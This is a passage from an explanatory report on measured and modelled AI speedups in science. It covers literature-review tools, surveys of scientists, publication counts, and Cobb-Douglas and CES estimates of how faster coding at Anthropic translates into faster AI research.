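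### What the saved hours may cost

AI may miss relevant studies. Egan's two researchers started with the same brief, but their final lists of 20 and 22 studies had only four in common. The researcher with AI considered 35 candidates, and the other considered 77. The AI-assisted list wasn't necessarily worse. Egan and colleagues found both lists credible, and two people working without AI might also have chosen different papers. But readers of the finished review can't tell which papers the search tool didn't show.

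Saving more time can mean missing more studies. *Performance and usability of machine learning for screening in systematic reviews* describes simulations with older software. In a review of antipsychotic drugs, training the software on more examples raised the estimated saving from 183 to 193 hours, but the share of relevant records it missed rose from 28% to 41%. Far fewer were missed when people checked the records that the software predicted were relevant.

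People miss studies too. The researchers who competed with otto-SR missed almost a fifth of the relevant articles, and otto-SR found 114 eligible studies for the 12 Cochrane reviews, where the original reviewers had found 64. If some of the extra studies came out after the original searches, the gap is weaker evidence of human error. It still suggests that it is fairer to compare AI tools with ordinary reviewers, who get tired, than with a perfect search.

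Errors in the extracted data are also easy to overlook, especially missing values. In the two-year evaluation, the AI left out more data when a study's findings were not statistically significant. If nobody noticed, a review could make a treatment look more effective than it is. Reviewers who check an AI's table against the papers row by row find wrong numbers more easily than missing ones. Elicit concedes that checking takes up much of the time that other tools save. It links each extracted value to the quote or table it came from, which should make checking faster but can't show reviewers results that the AI skipped.

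Human extraction has the same weakness. In Gartlehner's study, the data were 91.0% accurate with AI and 89.0% without it. Major errors were about equally common (2.5% with AI and 2.7% without), and missing items were the most common mistake in both cases. AI errors may also be easier to look for. In the test where Claude took 89 seconds per trial, 79 of its 98 errors concerned numbers of participants, so a reviewer could check those first. These results are good evidence that AI with human checking doesn't make extraction less accurate, but they don't support skipping the checks.

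The effect of reading less deeply is harder to measure. Egan's researcher without AI had to open many papers during the scanning stage, which made it quicker to choose among them later. The one with AI had read summaries and needed four more hours to choose. Egan and colleagues compared the finished reviews, not what the two researchers had learned, so their results would not show any lasting loss of understanding. In the trial with developers learning a new programming library, those who used AI scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Scientists who read only summaries might also learn less, but none of these studies tested that. A scientist who used the saved hours to read the five most important papers carefully might understand more than before.

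### Does this apply to everyday reading?

Researchers do most of their reading outside systematic reviews, for example to find out whether anyone has tried an idea or what a new paper means for their own experiment. A missed study usually matters less in this kind of reading, and nobody requires two people to check every number, so AI should save a larger share of the time than it does in a review. But researchers also read to get ideas and to learn which results to trust, and it's unclear how much of that a summary can replace.

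The questions in OpenScholar's test are closer to this kind of reading, since experts needed about 56 minutes for each. The test didn't time people using the tool, and the time saved would depend mostly on how they checked the answer. Suppose a scientist reads a long answer in seven minutes and spends two minutes on each of ten cited passages. That takes 27 minutes instead of 56, a speedup of 2.1x. If the scientist reads three of the cited papers for 15 minutes each instead of checking passages, the total is 52 minutes, a speedup of 1.08x.

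Avis (2026) tested chatbots, research assistants and review tools on 19 rapid evidence reports for development and diplomacy. The tools were promising for early research but limited on complex questions with many parts. These findings fit the other evidence, but they don't measure time saved.

### Literature tools as answer-only use

OpenScholar, the summaries in the mpox trial and Egan's chatbots are all answer-only uses, or close to it. When people checked the output, the measured speedups were mostly 1.2x to 1.3x, both for extraction and for Egan's whole review. These figures come from older models and a few dozen people at most, so they are weak evidence of how much time the same kind of use would save today.

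A system like otto-SR is closer to supervised delegation, because it works through thousands of records before a person looks at the results. Much of the time it saves comes from articles that nobody reads. Requiring a person to approve each rejected abstract would remove most of that saving, because screening consists of reading abstracts.

Some large savings are possible without giving the AI more freedom. In the test of older extraction software, the usual method, in which one person extracts the data and another verifies them, took 32.3 hours for 75 trials. If the software helps the first person and the second still verifies, the total falls to 28.6 hours, a 1.13x speedup. If the software replaces the first person and one human checks everything it extracted, the total is 17.9 hours, a 1.80x speedup. A human-in-the-loop restriction would allow this use, because a person still checks every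 number. The extra speed comes from having one person look at the data instead of two, so nobody catches what that person misses.

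## How much faster do scientists work overall?

Scientists spend only part of their week searching and reading, and the rest on experiments, analysis, writing, teaching and meetings. No sound randomized trial seems to have measured how AI changes an experienced scientist's speed across the whole job, so the evidence comes from surveys, usage records, economic models and counts of papers.

Three large reports from autumn 2026 cover scientists in many fields. Most of their authors work for or with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell the AI tools studied. The reports measured what scientists use AI for, but not how long the work took with and without it. Their speed figures are either scientists' own estimates or the output of a model.

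### Which tasks scientists give to AI

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,049 sessions in which people on individual plans used the chatbot Claude or the coding agent Claude Code for research in August and September 2026. An AI model identified which sessions were scientific work, then assigned each of those to a field and to one of 7,262 research tasks. The study's researchers kept only these labels and did not read the conversations.

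The AI model that assigned the labels chose the right field for 83% of 5,000 artificial test transcripts and the right task for 69%, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. The totals for broad kinds of work are more reliable than those for single tasks.

Anthropic compared these sessions with an estimate of how researchers divide their research time, which leaves out teaching and reviewing.

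| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Scientists use Claude a lot for analysis and writing, but much less for gathering data, which takes the largest share of their time. In an Anthropic survey of 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, respondents ranked ideas first in importance for research results and data gathering second. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) explains that gathering data often means physical work, and that some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves. Ideas may also come up in sessions labelled as something else.

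These shares don't show how much time AI saved, since a two-minute question and a day's analysis each count as one session.

### A model of what AI could take over

The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI could save 27% to 52% of the hours in a new piece of research, with a median of 38%, if scientists used its current abilities fully. In Anthropic's economic model, the resulting gain in scientific output for a fixed research budget is 2.02x in statistics, 1.96x in computer science and 1.41x in chemistry.

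The saved hours convert to similar speedups: 1.37x for saving 27% of the hours, 1.61x for 38% and 2.08x for 52%. But researchers would get these speedups only if nobody had to check the AI's work. If checking took a quarter of the saved time, the 1.61x speedup would fall to 1.40x.

The model also covers a scenario in which AI does everything except physical work. Output then rises 15 to 16 times in some fields but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If each project still needed the same amount of physical work, the gain in those three fields could not exceed about 2.5x (1 ÷ 0.4). The model's higher figure probably depends on a further assumption, such as that more analysis can replace some experiments.

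Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news summary, stresses that these gains are simulated, not observed. The estimates don't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, or for the quality of the hypotheses. They also depend on the judgment of an AI model, which rated what AI can do. They are useful for comparing fields, since the difference between statistics and chemistry depends mostly on how much of the work is physical, but they are weak evidence of how much faster anybody works now.

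### What scientists report about their own speed

OpenAI's report *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) is closer to present practice. It covers over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. According to OpenAI's summary page for the report, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

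The team also surveyed 251 of the participants, who estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI for results of equal quality (Zhidongxi, *科学家拿AI干什么？*, 2026). The gain was largest for coding, which they thought would take nearly three times as long without AI, while developing ideas would take twice as long. But about 45% said that having to check or correct the AI's answers limited their value, according to Xu's Chinese news report *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026).

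Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). For someone who works 40 hours a week, this means doing about 47 hours' worth of work, a speedup of 1.18x.

The two surveys may not conflict as much as 1.9x and 1.18x suggest. Anthropic's database of scientific work puts teaching, reviewing and other non-research tasks at 63.4% of a researcher's time, which leaves about 14.6 hours for research in a 40-hour week. At 1.9x, the same research takes 7.7 hours, which saves about seven hours and speeds up the whole week by about 1.2x. The close match with 1.18x is partly luck, because the three figures come from different groups of scientists, and people also use AI for teaching. The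 calculation still shows how a scientist can honestly report almost doubling the speed of their research when their whole week speeds up much less.

Both estimates are probably too high. OpenAI's participants had signed up for an AI plan, and Google's came from online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted in Xu's report, doubts the gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. If scientists overestimated their speed as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the 1.9x speedup on research tasks would be about 1.3x, and the speedup over the whole week about 1.09x. Nobody has timed scientists in a comparable trial, so this correction is only a guess.

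*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) shows how loosely people estimate speedups. In that study, scientists wrote a climate report with an AI system and afterwards estimated how much faster it had made them. All of them answered at least 2x, but 54% chose 2x to 3x and 31% chose more than 10x. Their estimates of how long a comparable task would take without AI varied much less, from 100 to a little over 200 hours. The scientists' different roles may explain some of the spread in speedup estimates, but probably not all of it.

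### How closely scientists supervise the AI

Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision of the AI's output after about a third of requests, and more often when a task required more scientific expertise. These data come from real use, but an AI model classified the messages and nobody could check its labels against the text.

Scientists may still have checked or discarded the answers in the other two thirds. They could have run the code or opened the cited paper without sending a follow-up message. The figure suggests that much academic use is still a conversation in which the scientist stays involved, but it doesn't measure how much time this takes.

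*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports, citing Codreanu, that in Google's survey 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. As a rough estimate, if the seven hours saved don't already allow for checking, and checking takes a quarter of them, the real saving is 5.25 hours and the speedup for a 40-hour week falls from 1.18x to 1.13x.

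AI already has more autonomy in specialised tools. In biology and biomedicine, it had a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of sessions with Claude Science, a version of Claude for researchers, compared with 23.7% of sessions with ordinary Claude.

### Why laboratory experiments gain least

AI can suggest a cell experiment in seconds, but the cells still take days to grow. In Google's survey, about 44% of scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These answers are opinions about a trend, which could also have other causes, such as tighter budgets that slow experiments.

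Checking also takes longer in a laboratory. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, and a programmer can run tests, but if an AI predicts what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. A biologist who receives ten times as many predictions has a harder time choosing which to test, and may not make discoveries any sooner.

Automated laboratories could remove part of this limit. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these labs can handle only a limited range of experiments so far, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. The labs can also be too expensive for most research groups.

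AI might also speed up physical work by explaining a technique or finding out why an experiment failed. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks, including growing cells. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. The researchers wanted to know whether AI makes it easier for untrained people to learn skills that could be misused.

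The AI made no significant difference to the main result, the share of people who completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

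This is decent evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It is weak evidence about how fast experts work. Beginners often fail because they lack manual skill, for instance by contaminating a dish, and written advice doesn't fix that quickly. Experts have the manual skill and may lack only one detail, such as the right concentration for an unfamiliar cell type, which an AI could supply in a minute. They can also recognise bad advice. But an expert who has done a procedure hundreds of times has little to ask, just as the maintainers in METR's first trial gained least on the work they knew best. The laboratory trial also measured whether people succeeded, while an expert's gain would mostly be time saved on work that would have succeeded anyway.

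### The materials laboratory that dropped out of the evidence

For about six months, the missing trial with experts appeared to exist. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about a large American company that had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in randomly chosen waves. He claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes of new products, and that the best scientists gained the most.

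The paper spread quickly because it claimed to follow professional scientists in their real jobs, use a randomized design, and trace the gain from ideas to products. No other study combined all three. The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it, newspapers covered it, and other researchers cited it as the main evidence on AI and scientific discovery.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised concerns about the work, and MIT reviewed it. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked that the paper be withdrawn from the preprint site and the journal considering it. Acemoglu and Autor also disowned the paper. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy.

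The percentages from this paper are therefore not evidence for or against a speedup. Articles and forecasts written before May 2025 may still rely on them, sometimes indirectly. Readers can discard the claim that AI increased materials discovery by 44%, which comes from this paper.

### Do scientists publish more with AI?

Databases of papers cover millions of scientists and don't depend on anyone's memory. In December 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues published a study in *Science* of about two million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from 2018 to mid-2024. They used software that detects wording typical of language models and dated each scientist's adoption of AI to their first flagged abstract. They then compared how many papers adopters and similar non-adopters posted before and after that date.

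Scientists who adopted AI posted about 36% more papers on a site used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, about 53% more on a biology site and 60% more on a social-science site. The increase was largest among scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, between 43% and 89%, which suggests that help with writing in English explains part of the increase.

The study isn't a randomized trial, and scientists may have started using AI when they had more to publish anyway. The detector can identify adoption only from a paper, so it is more likely to do so during a productive period. It also misses people who use AI without leaving traces in the text, who then count as non-adopters. The first two problems would exaggerate the gain, and the third would tend to understate it.

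*Coding agents in the social sciences* (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers about their output over the previous six months. The 20% who regularly used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and career stage, and had started around 10% more empirical projects. But there was no evidence that they had submitted more papers to journals. Perhaps journal submissions had not caught up yet, or agents help more with starting a project than with perfecting a paper. The agent users may also have been more productive before they started using agents. Anthropic was running a randomized experiment with the same population to separate these explanations.

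Hao and colleagues, in a *Nature* paper of January 2026, studied a different kind of AI over a much longer period. They searched 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 onwards for those that used AI as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies images. Scientists who used AI this way published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

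The factor of three compares scientists who use AI methods with scientists who don't, so it is not a speedup. Scientists who use AI methods may belong to larger and better-funded groups, and large groups produce more papers per person because each paper has more authors. Most of the methods in the data also don't involve chatbots or coding agents.

### Why more papers need not mean faster science

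Writing takes up too little of research for faster writing alone to explain gains like these. Anthropic estimates that writing and communication take 16% of research time. Even if AI did all of it instantly, a scientist could finish only 1 ÷ 0.84, or 1.19 times as many projects. People who write in a second language may spend longer on writing and therefore gain more. But an increase of 36% to 60% must also come from other sources, such as faster coding, results that would previously have gone unpublished, more hours of work, or one finding split between two papers. Some of these are useful to science, but only faster coding means that research itself became faster.

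The average paper may also become less valuable. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to go on to appear in a journal or at a conference. Among papers with signs of AI, the relationship was reversed. Polished prose used to be a rough sign of careful work, but it no longer is, so editors and readers have to examine the content more closely. Authors' productivity figures don't include that time. If each paper needs three reviewers for five hours each, a field that submits 1,000 more papers a year needs 15,000 more hours of reviewing from the same scientists. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, finds this worrying because many journals restrict or forbid it.

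Individual scientists can also benefit from AI while science as a whole explores less. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place papers on a map, where papers on similar topics are close together. Research that used AI covered 4.63% less of the map than research that didn't. Papers that built on the same earlier work also engaged with each other 22% less. This is probably because AI methods work best where data are already plentiful, which draws scientists towards established questions.

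When researchers study a narrower range of topics, counting papers can't show how much faster science is progressing. If ten groups use AI to answer the same popular question in half the time, they publish ten papers sooner but together produce roughly one new finding. The narrower range isn't necessarily a loss, since solving a few important problems quickly may be worth more than studying many slowly.

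## How does a faster task become faster research?

A researcher who codes five times as fast with AI doesn't finish research five times as fast, because coding is only part of the job. The overall gain also depends on how the researcher uses the freed time and on limits other than people's time, such as the computing power available for experiments.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest calculation assumes that the researcher does exactly the same work as before. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as ever. The overall speedup is then:

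1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a whole program runs when they speed up one part of it.

If coding takes half of an eight-hour day and AI makes it 2x as fast, the four hours of coding shrink to two and the day's work takes six hours, a speedup of 1.33x. At 5x, the coding takes 48 minutes and the day's work 4.8 hours, a speedup of 1.67x. If coding took no time at all, the other four hours would remain, so the overall speedup can't exceed 2x. Going from 5x to instant coding raises the overall speedup by the same amount as going from 2x to 5x, about 0.33x.

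AI can also create new work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much of the company's own research and engineering AI has taken over, reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because staff now produce much more code. If coding is 5x as fast but the researcher spends an extra 48 minutes a day checking the result, the day's work takes 5.6 hours and the speedup drops from 1.67x to 1.43x.

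### When researchers shift their time

Amdahl's law gives the uplift on old tasks. But researchers who code faster usually don't stop early with the same results. They might run three analyses where they used to run one. To put a value on the extra work, economists use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of different kinds of work into one total output. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

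Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, and N is the amount of other work, such as thinking, writing and meetings. All three are relative to their levels before AI. β is the share of time spent coding before AI. METR's earlier example of documents and code changes, which used a square root, is the case where β is one half.

As in that example, a researcher who codes 5x as fast should still code for half the day, producing five times as much code and the same amount of everything else. Output rises to √5, or 2.24x, compared with 1.67x under Amdahl's law. There is no longer a ceiling, but a researcher would have to code 100x as fast to get 10x the output.

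A more general formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The elasticity σ describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If writing the same amount of code takes 1% less time relative to other work, a researcher who plans the day well will raise the ratio of code to other work by σ%.

When σ is below 1, coding and thinking are complements. An extra experiment is of little use until somebody has worked out what to test, so a researcher who codes faster should spend more of the day thinking. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. The researcher can build and compare five designs instead of reasoning about which is best, and so should spend more of the day coding. At exactly 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. At 0, coding and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, which gives Amdahl's law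 again.

The table shows the overall gain when coding took half the time before AI and AI doesn't help with anything else.

| Coding speedup | σ = 0 (Amdahl) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.37x | 1.41x | 1.50x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 1.91x | 2.24x | 3.00x |
| no limit | 2x | 4x | no limit | no limit |

The elasticity σ hardly affects the overall gain when coding is 2x as fast, but when coding is 5x as fast, the gain could be anywhere from 1.67x to 3x depending on σ. Nobody has a good measurement of σ for research work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated AI research, assumes rather than shows that research tasks are complements.

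### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In a July 2026 note, Kwa avoids this problem by starting from how much code people produce instead of how fast they write it. The data come from Anthropic's essay. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged 8 times as many lines of code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024, when the figure was roughly constant. This is an average, so the median contributor may not have produced 8 times as much.

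Kwa first assumes that a new line of code is as useful as an old one. He also assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives a researcher uplift (the gain in a researcher's total output) of 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

This calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3x as fast, the uplift would be 3.22x. The result depends more on the share of time spent coding before AI, and Kwa is quite uncertain about that share. The uplift would be 2x if coding took a third of the time and 4.3x if it took 70%.

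### Why the elasticity hardly matters here

If we know only how fast people code, the overall gain depends a lot on σ. Kwa's estimate hardly does, because the amount of code also reflects how people chose to spend their time. In the CES model, three quantities are linked:

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

M is the growth in code output, g is how many times faster people code per hour, and U is the researcher uplift. Given that M is 8, each value of σ determines g and U.

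| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If coding and thinking are strong complements, researchers moved much of their time away from coding. They must then have become extremely fast at coding to produce 8 times as much code, and they also got much more of their other work done. If coding and thinking are close substitutes, researchers moved nearly all their time into coding. A much smaller speedup per hour would then be enough to produce the same amount of code, and they did much less of everything else. The overall gain is close to 2.8x in both cases.

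The match is partly luck. Near σ = 1, a small change in σ changes the logarithm of U by about:

β × (1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)² ÷ 2] × (change in σ)

The part in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so raising σ by 1 raises the uplift by about 2%. If code output had grown 30-fold instead, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5x for σ = 0.5 and 8.5x for σ = 2. Anthropic's code output was still rising quickly in mid-2026, so the method's estimate will soon depend more on σ.

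Kwa also uses the 8x figure to rule out low elasticities. With σ = 0, code output could at most have doubled. With σ = 0.3, researchers would be coding 114 times as fast and spending 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. But this reasoning works only if researchers divide their time in the way that best serves research. A sceptic could conclude instead that σ is low and that Anthropic's staff write more code than their research needs. Records of how much time they now spend coding would help, since a share near one half would suggest σ is close to 1.

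### Is the extra code worth as much as the old?

Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and not their quality. If coding took half the time before AI, the researcher uplift stays above 2x as long as the real increase in code is more than 4x, which means the line count exaggerates the increase by less than a factor of two.

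AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and their changes with AI were about 1.83 times as long, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the central figure sketchy. If that ratio held at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be 4.4x and the uplift about 2.1x.

Kwa doubts that longer code accounts for much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code in the first of those quarters, so a switch to wordier AI code can't explain most of the later rise. But AI code may also get longer over time, because researchers who work very fast may stop reading it and cutting it down.

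Some of the new code comes from Cadillac tasks, which hardly needed doing. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and that the engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. If half of the merged lines were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, 8 times the lines would be worth 4.4 times as much, and the uplift would again be about 2.1x. Some code also goes into products, which may be very valuable to the company without speeding up its research.

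AI probably also speeds up some kinds of coding more than others. It may save a great deal of time on low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, and much less on code that controls an expensive training run. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, and that the two kinds of code are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

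If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, an 8x increase in lines implies that low-stakes code became 22.6x as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8x. Researchers would now spend about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, which would make up about three quarters of the lines. They would produce 11.8 times as much low-stakes code as before and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code. All the code together would be worth 6.2 times as much as before, so the uplift is √6.2, or 2.49x. When Kwa varies the old share of low-stakes code from 30% to 90%, the uplift ranges from 2.66x to 2.33x. When Kwa also allows for wordier code, the range is 1.84x to 2.08x.

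The calculation also overestimates the speedup if people write extra code because they enjoy it. Suppose AI makes coding 5x as fast, and a researcher responds by coding for 80% of the day instead of half. They produce 5 × 1.6 = 8 times as much code, the figure Anthropic reported, but only 0.4 times as much of everything else. By the Cobb-Douglas formula, their output is √(8 × 0.4), or 1.79x, while Kwa's method would give 2.83x. The best split of the day would give 2.24x. Kwa thinks some of this extra coding is likely, since coding with AI is often more fun, and that the distortion probably grows as AI gets better.

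After weighing these objections, Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2x, with about 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper on METR's first trial. Rush agrees that an individual researcher could plausibly reach 2x but thinks Kwa has concluded too much from one metric. He guesses that the code is 1.5 times as wordy and that perhaps half of it has very little value. That leaves a real increase of about 2.5x, "and then the argument falls apart". The square root of 2.5 is 1.58, close to the 1.55x that Redwood Research estimated in the spring. Rush also thinks Kwa gives too little weight to which people the count covers. Anthropic divides by everyone who has merged code in the past twelve months, so the average can change when occasional contributors come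 or go.

The disagreement is mostly about quantities that Anthropic could measure, such as how many lines of code old and new programs use for the same function. Until it measures them, the code count is consistent with an uplift of about 1.6x to 2.8x, and the range is wider if coding didn't take half the time before AI.

### Adding computing power

Even researchers who do everything 2.8x as fast won't make 2.8x as much progress in AI research. To find out whether an idea works, they usually have to train or run a model, and a laboratory has a limited number of chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research combines people and machines in another Cobb-Douglas formula:

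research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, the second term is 1, and a researcher uplift of 2.83x gives a research speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x. A 2x research speedup would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. Kwa thinks this explains why Anthropic could write in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress, although he puts the uplift of its researchers above 2x.

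Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If algorithms improve 1.77x as fast and training runs grow at their old pace, overall progress is about 1.5x as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3).

| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Lines of merged code per person | 8x |
| Researcher uplift, with half the time on coding | 2.83x |
| Speed of research on algorithms, with the same computing power | 1.77x |
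| Speed of AI progress overall, with the usual growth in training runs | 1.51x |

Laboratories also increase their computing power. Kwa puts the growth at 3x a year, which multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or 1.64x, almost as much as the 1.77x from his uplift figure. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds faster growth at Anthropic, but he measures it in dollars and includes all uses of computing. AI assistance and new chips can therefore both speed up the same research, and it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

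### Where the exponents come from

The 0.55 and 0.45 are Greenblatt's own judgement, not estimates from data. He considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30x. The exponent on labour changes the result a good deal:

| Exponent on labour | Research speedup from a 2.83x researcher uplift | Researcher uplift needed for a 2x research speedup |
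|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37x | 10.1x |
| 0.5 | 1.68x | 4x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 3.5x |
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 2.7x |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates labour's exponent at 0.7, but from spending data. In a Cobb-Douglas model, an organisation that spends its money well spends a share on labour equal to labour's exponent, and American statistics suggest that about 70% of research and development spending goes on labour. Those statistics cover the whole economy, however, and leading AI companies spend a much larger share on chips, so the same reasoning would probably give them a lower exponent. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although much of that presumably went to serving customers.

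Anthropic's view seems to imply a low exponent. It reported that its staff estimated a productivity gain of about 4x, and added that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40x. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, that implies an exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt is very sceptical that doubling progress would take so large a gain, and thinks a researcher uplift of about 5x would be enough. He suggests that Anthropic may have meant something looser by productivity.

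Greenblatt and Lifland argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that labour matters a lot. They ask readers to imagine an AI company with the same total computing power as today's laboratories but fewer researchers and less working time. Readers who expect this company to make much less progress on algorithms should also expect much more progress from a company whose researchers work faster. The argument is a check on intuitions and doesn't provide an exponent.

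The Cobb-Douglas form may also be wrong, since people and computing power could be strong complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

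When they treated computing power itself as the input, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing power and research labor good substitutes. They then counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a laboratory could run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. These experiments had become more expensive, even relative to wages, because the largest models had grown so much. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, faster researchers produce no extra progress unless they can also run more large experiments.

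With fixed computing power and a weight of 0.55 on labour, a 2.83x researcher uplift would speed up research by 1.92x if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power were 2.58, by 1.55x if it were 0.5, and not at all if it were zero. Elasticity matters much more here than in Kwa's calculation, mainly because researchers can move their hours between tasks but can't convert them into computing power.

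Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they used a report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume it was always a third of training computing. They warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong, because this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant over time.

### Working backwards from faster progress

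The same formulas can be used to estimate how much faster researchers have become from the speedup in overall progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had a year earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that this required research on algorithms to become two to three times as fast. Cotra gives labour and computing power equal weight, so the researcher uplift is the square of the speedup in algorithms research, or 4x to 9x.

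Cotra thinks the figure has to be higher by now, perhaps 10x, but calls this estimate very uncertain. When a laboratory finds ideas faster, it also uses up the easy ones faster, so researchers have to keep speeding up to hold the new pace.

An error in the exponent has a larger effect when working backwards from the speed of research to the researcher uplift. If research on algorithms became 2.5x as fast, the researcher uplift would be 3.7x with an exponent of 0.7 and 21x with an exponent of 0.3. Working forwards from the 2.83x uplift, the same two exponents gave 2.07x and 1.37x.

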